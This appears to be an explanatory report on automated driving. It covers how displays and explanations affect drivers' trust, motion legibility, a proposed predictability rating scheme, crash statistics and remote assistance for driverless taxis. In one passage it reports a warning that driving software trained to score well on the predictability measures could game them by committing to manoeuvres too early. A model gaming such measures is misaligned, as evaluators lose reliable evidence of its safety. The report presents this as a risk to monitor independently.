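The display differed between four groups of drivers. The first group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, the second saw a green line for the car's planned path over the next three to five seconds, the third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. Half of the drivers in each group drove by day and half by night. Every driver met six hazards that the system failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. No alarm sounded, and the only clue on the display was a missing box or a planned path that ran through the hazard.

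After each event, drivers rated their trust and their situation awareness, which means noticing what is around them, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The table shows where ratings differed significantly from those given with no display. Awareness ratings ranged from 2.3 to 7 and trust ratings from 0 to 91.

| Display | Situation awareness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | +0.61 | No significant difference |
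| Planned path | No significant difference | +15.5 |
| Both | No significant difference | +20.8 |

Drivers who saw both the line and the boxes marking detected objects scored 0.45 points lower on awareness than those who saw only the boxes. The line may have taken attention away from the boxes, or reassured drivers enough that they looked less carefully.

Drivers took over in time in about 85% of the events that Wang and colleagues analysed. Darkness and hidden hazards made success much less likely, while the type of display had no significant overall effect. The experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from displays. Drivers who reported greater awareness succeeded more often, and Wang and colleagues conclude that displays can help by raising awareness. But drivers rated their awareness after the event, so someone who had just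 avoided a pedestrian may have felt more aware because of that success.

The boxes also require drivers to notice when one is missing. Carsten and Martens raised a similar problem with Tesla's dashboard picture of surrounding traffic, which shows what the car has detected and leaves the driver to infer what it has missed. They thought the picture was better at building trust than at keeping a Level 2 driver ready to take over, partly because it draws the driver's eyes away from the road. Wang and colleagues projected their boxes onto the driver's view of the road, which reduces this distraction, but drivers still have to notice what the car has missed.

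Displays of uncertainty have had mixed results. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), a study of how to design such displays, mentions an experiment in which a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty increased both awareness and trust. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, cite research in which information about uncertainty could lower trust. Lower trust may be appropriate if the system really is uncertain. It is harder to help users when the system is wrong but detects no uncertainty, because there is then nothing to display. Carsten and Martens question for a similar reason whether a failing system's self-diagnosis is useful.

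### When explanations go wrong

Explanations can also tell people why the car is doing something. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research in which people drove more safely when they heard both what the car was doing and why, but preferred to hear only why. Drivers' preferences are therefore not a reliable guide to what will keep them safe.

Kaufman and colleagues studied what happens when an explanation is wrong. They showed 232 people short videos of a simulated driverless car, with a spoken and written explanation of each manoeuvre. Each person watched nine situations in three versions that differed only in the explanation. If the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct version explained that. A second version gave a wrong reason (a cyclist), and a third also gave a wrong action (merging right). Kaufman and colleagues excluded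 three situations in which the driving was flawed.

| Average result | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

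Confidence in the driving fell by almost half from the correct version to the worst one, although the car drove equally well in both. It fell further when the wrong action the car announced would have caused a crash if carried out. This drop in confidence may be reasonable, although Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising. A car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have misidentified the pedestrian, so a passenger has reason to wonder whether it makes other mistakes.

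Every version of the experiment included an explanation, so it can't show whether a correct explanation is better than none. Participants averaged about 24 years old and watched videos, with no car to take over. Seeing the same drive three times may also have made the errors stand out more than they would on the road.

More detailed explanations are more likely to reveal the car's mistakes. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) compared vague explanations with specific ones and found no significant effect on how safe passengers felt. But passengers felt less safe when specific explanations revealed many perception errors rather than few. Some of these errors may be harmless, such as mistaking a van for a bus. A company could hide them by giving vague explanations, but passengers would then lose information that might matter in another situation.

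How a car delivers an explanation matters too. Taylor, Wang and Jeon had 30 people drive a simulated Level 3 car with a voice assistant. One version gave the situation and the reason together, and the other gave the reason only if the driver asked. The information was all accurate for half of the drivers and 67% accurate for the rest. Drivers found the assistant that waited for a question more natural and quicker to respond. Those who received fully accurate information took over faster with either version, and obeyed more takeover requests with the version that waited.

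Extra information does not always help users, even when it is correct. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* summarises an experiment in which displays inside the car improved people's experience but further explanations on a smartphone added nothing. In another experiment, showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort. Taylor and colleagues cite a target-recognition task from 1996 in which detailed information led to the best performance when the automated assistant was reliable and the worst when it was not. People apparently relied on well-explained answers without checking them enough. Such overreliance is a particular concern at Level 2, where the driver must catch errors.

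### Trust and trustworthiness

Many of these experiments measure people's trust in the car rather than its trustworthiness. Ekman uses a common definition by the researchers Lee and See, in which trust is the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. A car's trustworthiness is how well it does what people rely on it to do. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the car can do.

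Carsten and Martens point out that a person can have perfectly calibrated trust in a very unreliable system by trusting it very little. Too much trust leads to misuse, such as reading a phone in a Level 2 car, and too little leads to disuse, when people leave a helpful system switched off. The right amount also varies by situation, since a car may be reliable on a straight motorway but not at a junction with pedestrians.

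Users' trust in an automated vehicle can change even when its driving stays the same. In the simulator study by Wang and colleagues, drivers who saw the car's planned path trusted it more, although every car failed to handle the same six hazards. Viewers of the videos trusted the car less after a wrong explanation, even though every car drove well. Some of the extra trust in the simulator may have been justified, because a car that shows its plan is easier to supervise. But neither result means that a manufacturer should judge a display by how much trust it produces.

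People's behavior can also differ from what they report. Carsten and Martens describe a study in which many people took over from a simulated car in situations they had said it could handle, while others did nothing in situations they had said it couldn't. Ratings from an online survey are therefore weak evidence of how the same people would behave in a moving car.

### Whether predictability is enough

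Predictability is one of several factors that affect how much people trust an automated car. In Ekman's 2020 thesis, people rode through seven everyday traffic situations in a car whose automation was staged. Their trust depended on whether the car's driving style let them tell what it would do next, how considerate the driving seemed, and how risky the situation was.

But correct expectations do not produce trust if the driver expects the vehicle to drive badly. The Tesla driver who said that his car would avoid only things that looked like cones had a clear expectation, and if he was right, he had good reason not to trust the car near anything else. This is why Carsten and Martens include a benefit to the driver in their definition of trust.

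A safe vehicle can also surprise its user. One driver in the interviews thought his car could detect pedestrians he couldn't see as he pulled out of a driveway. If such a car brakes for a child behind a hedge, the driver sees only an empty pavement and may mistake the stop for phantom braking. An explanation that mentions the child could help, provided it comes before he presses the accelerator.

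Ekman treats predictability as one part of what users learn about a car's performance, along with capability and reliability. Users can base their trust on this performance, on how the system works, and on what its designers intended it for. Trust that rests on several of these is more stable.

Predictability affects agency more directly. A driver who knows that the car can't handle a certain junction can take over beforehand, choose another route or leave the automation off. If the car fails there only occasionally, for no reason she can identify, she has to be ready to take over every time. One interviewed driver described this as always being a hundredth of a second away from grabbing the wheel, and found it exhausting.

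### Software that learned to drive

Some limits are easy to describe. Ford could state in one sentence which stationary vehicles its cruise control would ignore, and a driver who had read that sentence could have acted on it. Other driving software contains a learned policy, a way of choosing actions derived from large numbers of examples. Engineers can see what such a policy does in a test, but they may not be able to state the rule it followed.

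Perry and Ammari argue that this makes cars harder for drivers to understand. They draw on the sociologist Schulz-Schaeffer's argument that people can't use learned systems like ordinary tools with predefined functions. Perry and Ammari think this helps explain why so many drivers described their cars as hesitating or becoming overwhelmed. That is plausible, but the interviews don't establish it. The researchers did not compare drivers of learned systems with drivers of systems built on written rules, and people also talk this way about lifts and printers.

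A policy may be statistically predictable even if nobody can state it as a rule. A company could test it under 10,000 bridges and report how often it brakes for a shadow. That rate would help the company decide whether to release the software, but a driver approaching a particular bridge would still not know whether the car was about to brake. She could work out her own rule after enough trips, though a software update might make it wrong.

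## Whether other road users can predict the vehicle

A driver following an automated car towards a bridge also needs to know whether it is about to brake for a shadow. He can't see the car's displays and may have no experience of its software. If the car ahead has someone in the driver's seat, she can press the accelerator when it brakes unnecessarily. A driverless taxi has no one to do this, so the driver behind has to avoid the crash.

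ISO 26262 already counts people outside the vehicle among those who may be able to avoid harm, and Shinde and colleagues build the second half of their proposal on this idea. They define predictability as the extent to which affected road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do next, from its motion, its signals and the scene, before they have to commit to a response.

A driverless car has no driver to make eye contact with, so its motion matters most to other road users. Studies that Shinde and colleagues cite found that lights and sounds can help, but that a vehicle's movement is the most consistent clue to what it will do next. A passenger can wave a pedestrian across, but this could mislead the pedestrian, since the passenger does not decide when the car moves off.

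### Expected motion and revealing motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion, which engineers had often treated as the same. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it.

When a robot reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together, a straight reach is predictable, but for much of the way the hand could be heading for either bottle. If the hand swings out to one side, away from the wrong bottle, its goal becomes clear sooner, but few people would expect that path. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting, where people scrawl as usual in a diary but write more carefully when someone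 else has to read the text.

In their model, the observer expects efficient movement. Each path has a cost C, such as its length, and

predictability = exp(−C),

so the cheapest path scores highest. Legibility works in the other direction, using Bayes' rule. For each possible goal, the observer considers how likely the motion so far would be if that were the goal. A movement that is efficient for one goal and a detour for all the others gives the goal away.

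A car that brakes at the last comfortable moment before a crossing is predictable in this sense, because a pedestrian who knew it was going to stop would find nothing odd about it. But she doesn't know that, and until the car slows down she can't tell it apart from one that won't stop, so braking earlier is more legible.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction between predictable and legible motion on 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Viewers rated the predictable path 0.8 points closer to their expectations than the legible one on a seven-point scale. Other viewers stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a measure that gives higher scores for earlier correct guesses, they scored 6.75 with the legible path and 5.73 with the predictable one. Both effects were small, and HERB's "predictable" path was no more expected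 than its legible one. The researchers asked five more people how HERB would move and got five different answers. Pedestrians may disagree just as much about what a driverless car will do.

In another experiment, exaggerating the dot's path helped people recognise its goal earlier, but only up to a point. With the most exaggerated path, they were less confident halfway through and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. A car that stops 20 metres short of a crossing might similarly look as if it had broken down. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that abrupt changes of plan or jittery movement can still surprise people even when the goal is clear.

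### Four measures of predictability

Shinde and colleagues want vehicles to be predictable and legible, and propose four measures. Engineers first need a reference model of how vehicles usually move in a given situation, typically over the next three to five seconds in a city. They could build it from recordings of human drivers, for example. They also need a model of what an observer would infer from the vehicle's movements.

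Fit to expected motion is the share of paths in the reference model that are at least as unlikely as what the vehicle did. If a car hesitates at a green light, and only 20 of 1,000 reference paths are at least as unlikely, it scores 0.02. A low score should be explained, but it does not prove a fault, because the human drivers in the recordings may have had bad habits.

Clarity of intent describes how certain an observer is about the vehicle's goal:

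S = 1 − H / log |G|.

Here |G| is the number of possible goals and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H is the sum of each goal's probability multiplied by the logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. With two possible goals, stopping and not stopping, the score is 0 if the observer thinks they are equally likely and 1 if the observer is certain of one. If the observer thinks one goal is 90% likely, the entropy is 0.47 (with logarithms to base 2) and the score is 0.53.

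Agreement of signals with motion covers lead time, which is how long before a manoeuvre the car signals, and how often its signals conflict with its movements. Indicating right and moving left counts as a conflict.

The last measure, unexplained jerks, counts the moments when jerk exceeds a set limit and nothing explains it. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which people in a car feel as a jolt. Braking hard for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van doesn't count. That is reasonable because the vehicle had to brake, but the driver behind may not have seen the pedestrian. Shinde and colleagues accept an explanation if it is "observable or validated", so a stop could count as explained even though it surprised the drivers behind.

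### Is the pedestrian sure in time?

High clarity is little use to a pedestrian if it comes after she has had to decide. Shinde and colleagues therefore define a first-confidence time, t_θ, which is the earliest moment when the observer gives the vehicle's actual goal a probability of at least θ. The vehicle passes if

t_θ ≤ t_decision − Δt_response,

where t_decision is when the observer must commit to a response and Δt_response is the time she needs to prepare it.

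Suppose a woman is walking towards a crossing without traffic lights and will reach the kerb in 5 seconds. A car 44 metres from the crossing is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, and will stop 4 metres short of it. In one version, the car starts braking after 2 seconds, at 2.5 metres per second squared. In the other, it starts after 3 seconds and brakes twice as hard. The speeds and distances in the table are calculated from these figures, but the woman's estimates of the chance that the car will stop are invented.

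| Time | Early braking: speed and distance | Her estimate | Clarity | Late braking: speed and distance | Her estimate | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 27 km/h, 15.3 m | 75% | 0.19 | 36 km/h, 14.0 m | 20% | 0.28 |
| 3.5 s | 23 km/h, 11.8 m | 90% | 0.53 | 27 km/h, 9.6 m | 50% | 0 |
| 4.0 s | 18 km/h, 9.0 m | 95% | 0.71 | 18 km/h, 6.5 m | 80% | 0.28 |
| 4.5 s | 14 km/h, 6.8 m | 97% | 0.81 | 9 km/h, 4.6 m | 95% | 0.71 |
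| 5.0 s | 9 km/h, 5.3 m | 99% | 0.92 | 0 km/h, 4.0 m | 99% | 0.92 |

If she needs one second to respond, she has to be sure by 5 − 1 = 4 seconds. With θ set at 90%, she is sure of the early-braking car at 3.5 seconds, so it passes the test with half a second to spare. She is not sure of the late-braking car until 4.5 seconds, so it fails, even though it stops one second sooner. She would probably wait at the kerb and lose a little time.

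The table also shows why clarity alone is not enough. The late-braking car scores 0.28 for clarity at both 3 and 4 seconds, but at 3 seconds the woman wrongly thinks it probably won't stop.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The early-braking car only just passes if θ is 95%, and both cars fail if she needs two seconds to respond. Shinde and colleagues want engineers to set the response time separately for each type of observer, such as pedestrians, cyclists and truck drivers. Children would probably need their own model. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old who was crossing between junctions near a school in Santa Monica.

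A pedestrian who wrongly expects a car to stop is in more danger than one who wrongly expects it to keep going. An expert quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) observed that pedestrians can take slowing down as an invitation to cross. If a taxi slows to look for an address and then speeds up again, a pedestrian may already have stepped off the kerb.

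### From four measures to one class

Engineers convert each measure into a class from P0 to P3, and the vehicle's overall class is the worst of the four:

P = max(P_fit, P_intent, P_signals, P_jerks).

| Class | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| P0 | All four measures stay within their limits |
| P1 | They usually do, with isolated exceptions that engineers can explain |
| P2 | At least one fails in particular conditions or for particular observers |
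| P3 | One fails systematically, or several fail at once |

A car might move smoothly and as expected but often indicate the wrong way. It could then be rated P0 on three measures and P3 on the fourth. Averaging the ratings would hide the problem, while the worst-channel rule puts the whole car in P3.

Shinde and colleagues then combine predictability with transferability, their rating of the vehicle's own fallback, in which T0 is the best class and T3 the worst:

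C_u = min(3, T + penalty).

The penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2, and 2 for P3. The result runs from C0 to C3, like ISO's controllability classes.

A taxi might reliably reach the shoulder after a fault (T1) but hesitate at some junctions, so that other drivers can't tell whether it will go (P2). Its combined class is min(3, 1 + 1) = 2, or C2. Another might have a fully redundant fallback (T0) but regularly brake hard for no visible reason (P3). Its combined class is min(3, 0 + 2) = 2, also C2.

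The second taxi's C2 rating is doubtful. In ISO's scheme, C2 usually means that at least 90% of drivers would avoid harm, and this calculation does not show that 90% of following drivers could avoid a taxi that keeps braking without warning.

Shinde and colleagues give fallback more weight because engineers can measure it better. Engineers can cause a fault on purpose, under known conditions, and count how often the fallback succeeds. Predictability depends on who is watching, and its four measures have different units and thresholds that are harder to set. Shinde and colleagues therefore use fallback as the base and add predictability as a penalty. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertain evidence, but it could understate the danger of an unpredictable vehicle.

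They also describe an alternative that treats the two equally and simply takes the worse number, C_u = max(T, P). The first taxi would stay in C2, but the second would move to C3. Of the 16 possible combinations, the two rules disagree on four:

| Combination | Penalty rule | Maximum rule |
|---|---|---|
| T0 and P1 | C0 | C1 |
| T0 and P2 | C1 | C2 |
| T0 and P3 | C2 | C3 |
| T2 and P2 | C3 | C2 |

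The maximum rule is stricter with cars that have an excellent fallback but are harder to predict. It is more lenient with cars that are mediocre in both respects, because it doesn't add the two weaknesses together. Shinde and colleagues present their own rule only as an illustration, and suggest that experts could instead agree on a separate table for each type of situation.

A manufacturer could also train its driving software to score well on the four measures. Shinde and colleagues warn that software rewarded for showing its intent clearly might commit to a manoeuvre too early to abort it easily. A high score would then be weak evidence that real people understood the car, so the researchers want an independent monitor to judge how the finished vehicle drives.

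### How pedestrians respond

Real pedestrians may want more certainty than the 90% in the example. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), participants pressed a button when they would start to cross. When the approaching car yielded, more than 90% waited until it had stopped or almost stopped before crossing in front of it. The car was then 7.31 metres away on average, and its final stopping point was 4 metres away.

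One display, a moving pedestrian symbol on the yielding car, did help. With it, people started crossing at 9.69 metres on average. For the early-braking car in the table, the difference between the two distances amounts to about half a second. But a flashing symbol that identified the car as automated slightly increased the share of people who crossed in front of cars that did not yield. People may have thought it meant the car had detected them.

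Speed and distance also affect the decision to cross. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) checked its model against a controlled experiment in which people started to cross earlier when the car approached slowly from a short distance, even though the stopping distance was the same.

Pedestrians can also take advantage of a car they expect to stop. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a real automated vehicle, and the researchers recorded how close each person came to it before giving way. The vehicle hit nobody, but a human operator had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had deliberately tested the operator and would have been less aggressive without that protection. In the model that best matched the participants' behaviour, they treated a crash as no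 worse than losing three seconds. That figure clearly reflects the safety of the experiment, not how people value their lives. Still, it suggests that a car known to stop for everyone could spend a long time waiting at busy crossings, and its passenger could do nothing about it.

### Cars that stop and seem undecided

Other road users can find a stationary self-driving car as hard to interpret as a moving one. For their paper "The Halting Problem", Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos (University of Copenhagen, 2023). The difficulty, as *Walking with Robots* (2026) summarises it, is partly that the car stops and partly that other people can't tell whether it is giving way to them.

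Brown has also filmed self-driving cars in the United States. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he says that at junctions where all four roads must yield, the automated car stops and takes a long time to set off again. Sometimes it moves at the same moment as another car, then stops again. Human drivers usually settle such cases within a moment by rolling forward slightly or holding back.

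His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses, argues that stopping is not always the safe option. She says a vehicle should be able to go promptly when people make room for it. These studies examine a few encounters in detail, and the researchers look for moments when something goes wrong. The findings can help explain how confusion arises, but they don't measure how often it does.

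An automated car can also cause a serious crash without touching anyone. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres beyond an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Drivers coming off the ramp had very little time to realise that it was not going to move. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how four vehicles got round it in just over two minutes. A fifth, an SUV, collided with a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of the truck's passengers complained of back pain.

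### Who hits whom from behind

If automated cars often brake unexpectedly, other drivers should run into them more often. Rear-end crashes make up a large share of automated cars' accidents. In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025), the lead vehicle had stopped in 33% of 322 crashes and was slowing down in another 11%. But without crash rates, these shares don't show whether automated cars are hit from behind more often than other cars.

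Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, calculated rates for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. They compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas, excluding freeways. These are their results for rear-end crashes between two vehicles:

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
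|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hit it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

In 13 of Waymo's 15 rear-end crashes, the other driver ran into the Waymo. That share is high mostly because Waymos so rarely hit the car in front. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 22 crashes in which it hit the car in front and about 22 in which it was hit from behind. Other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but the confidence interval is wide enough that the true rates could be the same. Teoh and colleagues also had to judge from written descriptions which of Waymo's crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

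Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar imbalance across all American operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. Jang considered whether abrupt braking could explain some of this and found no sign that it did. Automated vehicles in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven ones. This is a weak test, because a car hit while it is still braking counts as moving. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (2025) mentions earlier research that points the other way, having found automated vehicles more vulnerable to rear-end crashes in autonomous mode than in conventional mode.

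Understanding AI reviewed reports of 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or red light. Unpredictable driving can hardly explain why a car was hit while waiting at a red light. Understanding AI suspected phantom braking in only a couple of cases.

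One such case happened in Austin in December 2025. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, a taxi moved off when the light turned green, then stopped because it had detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle". The pickup truck behind had also started moving and ran into it. If there was no emergency vehicle, the truck driver could not have anticipated the stop. In another Austin crash that month, according to a report to NHTSA, a Waymo stopped before a right turn for a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk, and a car hit it from behind. The driver behind may or may not have been able to see the pedestrian.

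### Driving like a human or by the rules

Robotaxi users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (Deng, 2026) wanted the cars to follow the unwritten customs of the road as well as the law. One complaint was that when the taxi hesitates, another vehicle may cut in and block it. A car that drove more like a human would probably reach its destination sooner, and other drivers would recognise what it was doing.

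Human driving includes speeding and following too closely, so engineers who copy it wholesale will copy these habits too. Driving customs also differ from place to place. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. This doesn't prove that cautious driving caused the difference, but it gives little reason to make the cars drive more like people. Shinde and colleagues state that a predictable vehicle need not imitate the average human.

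A car that strictly follows the rules is predictable to people who know the rules and expect the car to obey them. Many drivers don't expect that, because they are used to people who bend the rules. The rules also don't settle every situation. When two cars reach a junction at almost the same time, both drivers may know that the first to arrive should go but disagree about who that was.

The most promising approach is probably for automated vehicles to stay within legal limits and copy how good drivers communicate. A car can obey the speed limit and still brake early enough for a pedestrian to notice, or roll forward slightly at a junction when it is about to go. It would also have to be able to stop easily after it starts rolling, in case another driver goes first.

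People may also come to expect a different driving style from automated cars. If local drivers learn that a Waymo always waits, they could be surprised by one that pulls out as boldly as a human taxi driver. Early work by Dragan and Srinivasa suggests that people can become familiar with how a robot moves, but that this works less well when the movement is unnatural. Visitors who have never encountered a driverless taxi lack this familiarity.

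## How remote staff advise a vehicle that is stuck

A driverless taxi may pause at a junction as a precaution or because its software cannot interpret something. In the second case, no driver is there to sort out the problem, so the software sends a question to a person in an office. This is called remote assistance, and it works only if someone is free to answer and answers correctly.

### One request from start to end

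Suppose a taxi with a passenger on board comes up behind a delivery van that blocks its lane. The details differ between companies, but the request goes roughly like this:

1. The software cannot tell whether the van is parked or waiting in traffic, so the taxi slows down or stops.
2. It sends an agent images from its outside cameras, together with a question or a plan for getting past the van.
3. The company's system passes the request to a free agent who has the right training for it.
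4. The agent looks at the scene and answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The software compares the answer with what the sensors detect at that moment. It then follows the advice, delays it or rejects it.
6. The agent becomes available for a request from another vehicle.

This outline draws on letters that seven American companies wrote to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote staff of Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, because Waymo's agents see a vehicle only when it sends a request.

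If the van drives off before the agent answers, the taxi continues without the advice. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its vehicles resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before a person responds. They also send some requests as an extra check when they could already proceed with confidence. For other requests, the vehicle waits until a person replies, and these matter most to the passenger.

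### What stays on board

During remote assistance, the vehicle's own system steers, brakes, accelerates, avoids collisions and determines when to carry out a suggestion. Waymo's letter describes a car that received a suggested path but waited because a cyclist was about to ride into that path. If the connection fails, the vehicle is supposed to reach a safe stop by itself. Remote staff generally only advise, but Tesla's operators can also drive a stranded car directly at low speed.

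Remote advice can still strongly affect what a vehicle does. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, agents can approve manoeuvres outside a vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour. The software can refuse such a manoeuvre, but it cannot attempt one without a person's approval. At Motional, which develops driverless taxis, an agent can suggest two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area. Tesla's staff can change the destination, lock or unlock the doors and restart the car's systems.

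In the companies' descriptions, the passenger has no part in this exchange. A person in the back seat may see that the van's driver has gone into a shop, but the question goes to a remote agent who is looking at the van on a screen. Some passengers may prefer not to have the responsibility, but their influence on the trip depends partly on an agent they can't choose.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

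Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said some of the company's remote agents worked in the Philippines. Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, soon asked the Transportation Department to investigate agents based abroad, so the concern was bipartisan.

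*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) compares the replies. The delays in the table are one-way and given in milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

| Company | Where the agents work | Delay between vehicle and agent |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
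| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 |

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Roughly half of its agents are in the Philippines, where they work for outside contractors under Waymo's supervision. A separate team in the United States handles the most complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions and the police. The 70 agents include this team, so fewer are available for routine questions.

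Markey's office objects that Waymo's Philippine agents need only a local driving licence. The other companies require an American one, though Motional employs a few people who could not get a licence because of a disability. Waymo replies that it trains the agents on local road rules, tests their English, checks their driving records and retrains everyone every six months. In 2025 it had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit the programme, including its training.

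A licence shows that a person once passed a test, and Waymo's training could well cover more of what an agent needs. But Markey's concern about road rules is reasonable, because an agent may have to interpret an American sign or signal within seconds. An independent comparison of the two groups' error rates would help settle the matter, but neither Waymo's letter nor Markey's report contains one.

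Working hours also differ. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts and have three or four days off a week. May Mobility's shifts last seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Several of the companies keep personal phones out of the workplace because an agent reading a message could miss a detail, as a driver might.

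### Does distance matter?

Markey's office argues that distant agents may give outdated advice, and points out that the delay from Waymo's overseas centres is two-thirds longer than from its American ones. Waymo says the route through the network matters more than distance. Its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay.

Both claims can be true, and the difference in delay is small for this kind of work. A signal's round trip takes 0.3 seconds to an American centre and 0.5 seconds to one abroad. If the agent needs 20 seconds to answer, the longer route adds 1% to the total. A cyclist riding at 18 km/h moves one metre in the extra 0.2 seconds, but 100 metres while the agent prepares the answer. The vehicle therefore has to check the advice against the current scene wherever the agent sits.

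Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has found an equivalent limit for remote assistance. Its stronger criticism is that each company sets its own limit. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for delay, so outsiders can't tell what they consider acceptable.

### Why nobody says how often vehicles need help

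All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need human help. They gave several reasons:

- Waymo calls the figures trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also argues that the raw number of requests is not informative, because vehicles resolve most of them without an answer.
- May Mobility says that companies do not measure requests in the same way, so a comparison could mislead people. Its rate also changes quickly as the software improves.
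- Nuro says that details about its technology and operations could create security vulnerabilities or compromise privacy.
- Aurora says only that the frequency varies and that it has the necessary procedures in place.

Markey's office considers the figures essential for judging how autonomous the vehicles are. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) accepts that remote staff are not inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard. A car that often asks for help could be cautious or incompetent, and the number of requests alone doesn't show which.

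Waymo's and May Mobility's objections support a common definition more than they support secrecy. Companies could report how many requests they receive per thousand miles, how many a person answers and how many keep the car stopped. Motional did disclose that requests about unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its total in 2022 to about 6%, but these shares don't show whether the total rose or fell.

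### How many agents are enough?

A simple calculation shows how the number of agents relates to the number of requests. It uses a rule from the theory of queues known as Little's law:

average number of busy agents = requests per minute × minutes per answer.

Assume that 3,000 vehicles each send one request every 30 minutes and that an answer takes 20 seconds, or a third of a minute. The fleet size is Waymo's, but the other two figures are invented. The fleet then sends 3,000 ÷ 30 = 100 requests a minute, which keep

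100 × 1/3 ≈ 33 agents

busy. With 70 agents on duty, a vehicle would rarely have to wait.

If vehicles send requests three times as often, 300 arrive each minute and the company needs 300 × 1/3 = 100 agents. It has only 70, who can answer 210 requests a minute, so the queue at first grows by 90 a minute. Its growth slows as more vehicles wait, because a waiting vehicle sends no new requests. The queue levels off when 2,100 vehicles are still driving, since they produce 210 requests a minute. The other 900 are waiting or receiving an answer, and the wait and answer together take a little over four minutes on average.

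In this example, tripling the requests raises the time to get an answer from 20 seconds to more than four minutes. Waymo's real queue is probably less severe on an ordinary day, since many vehicles can continue without an answer. But not every agent is trained to handle every request, so the company may reach its limit with fewer requests than the example suggests.

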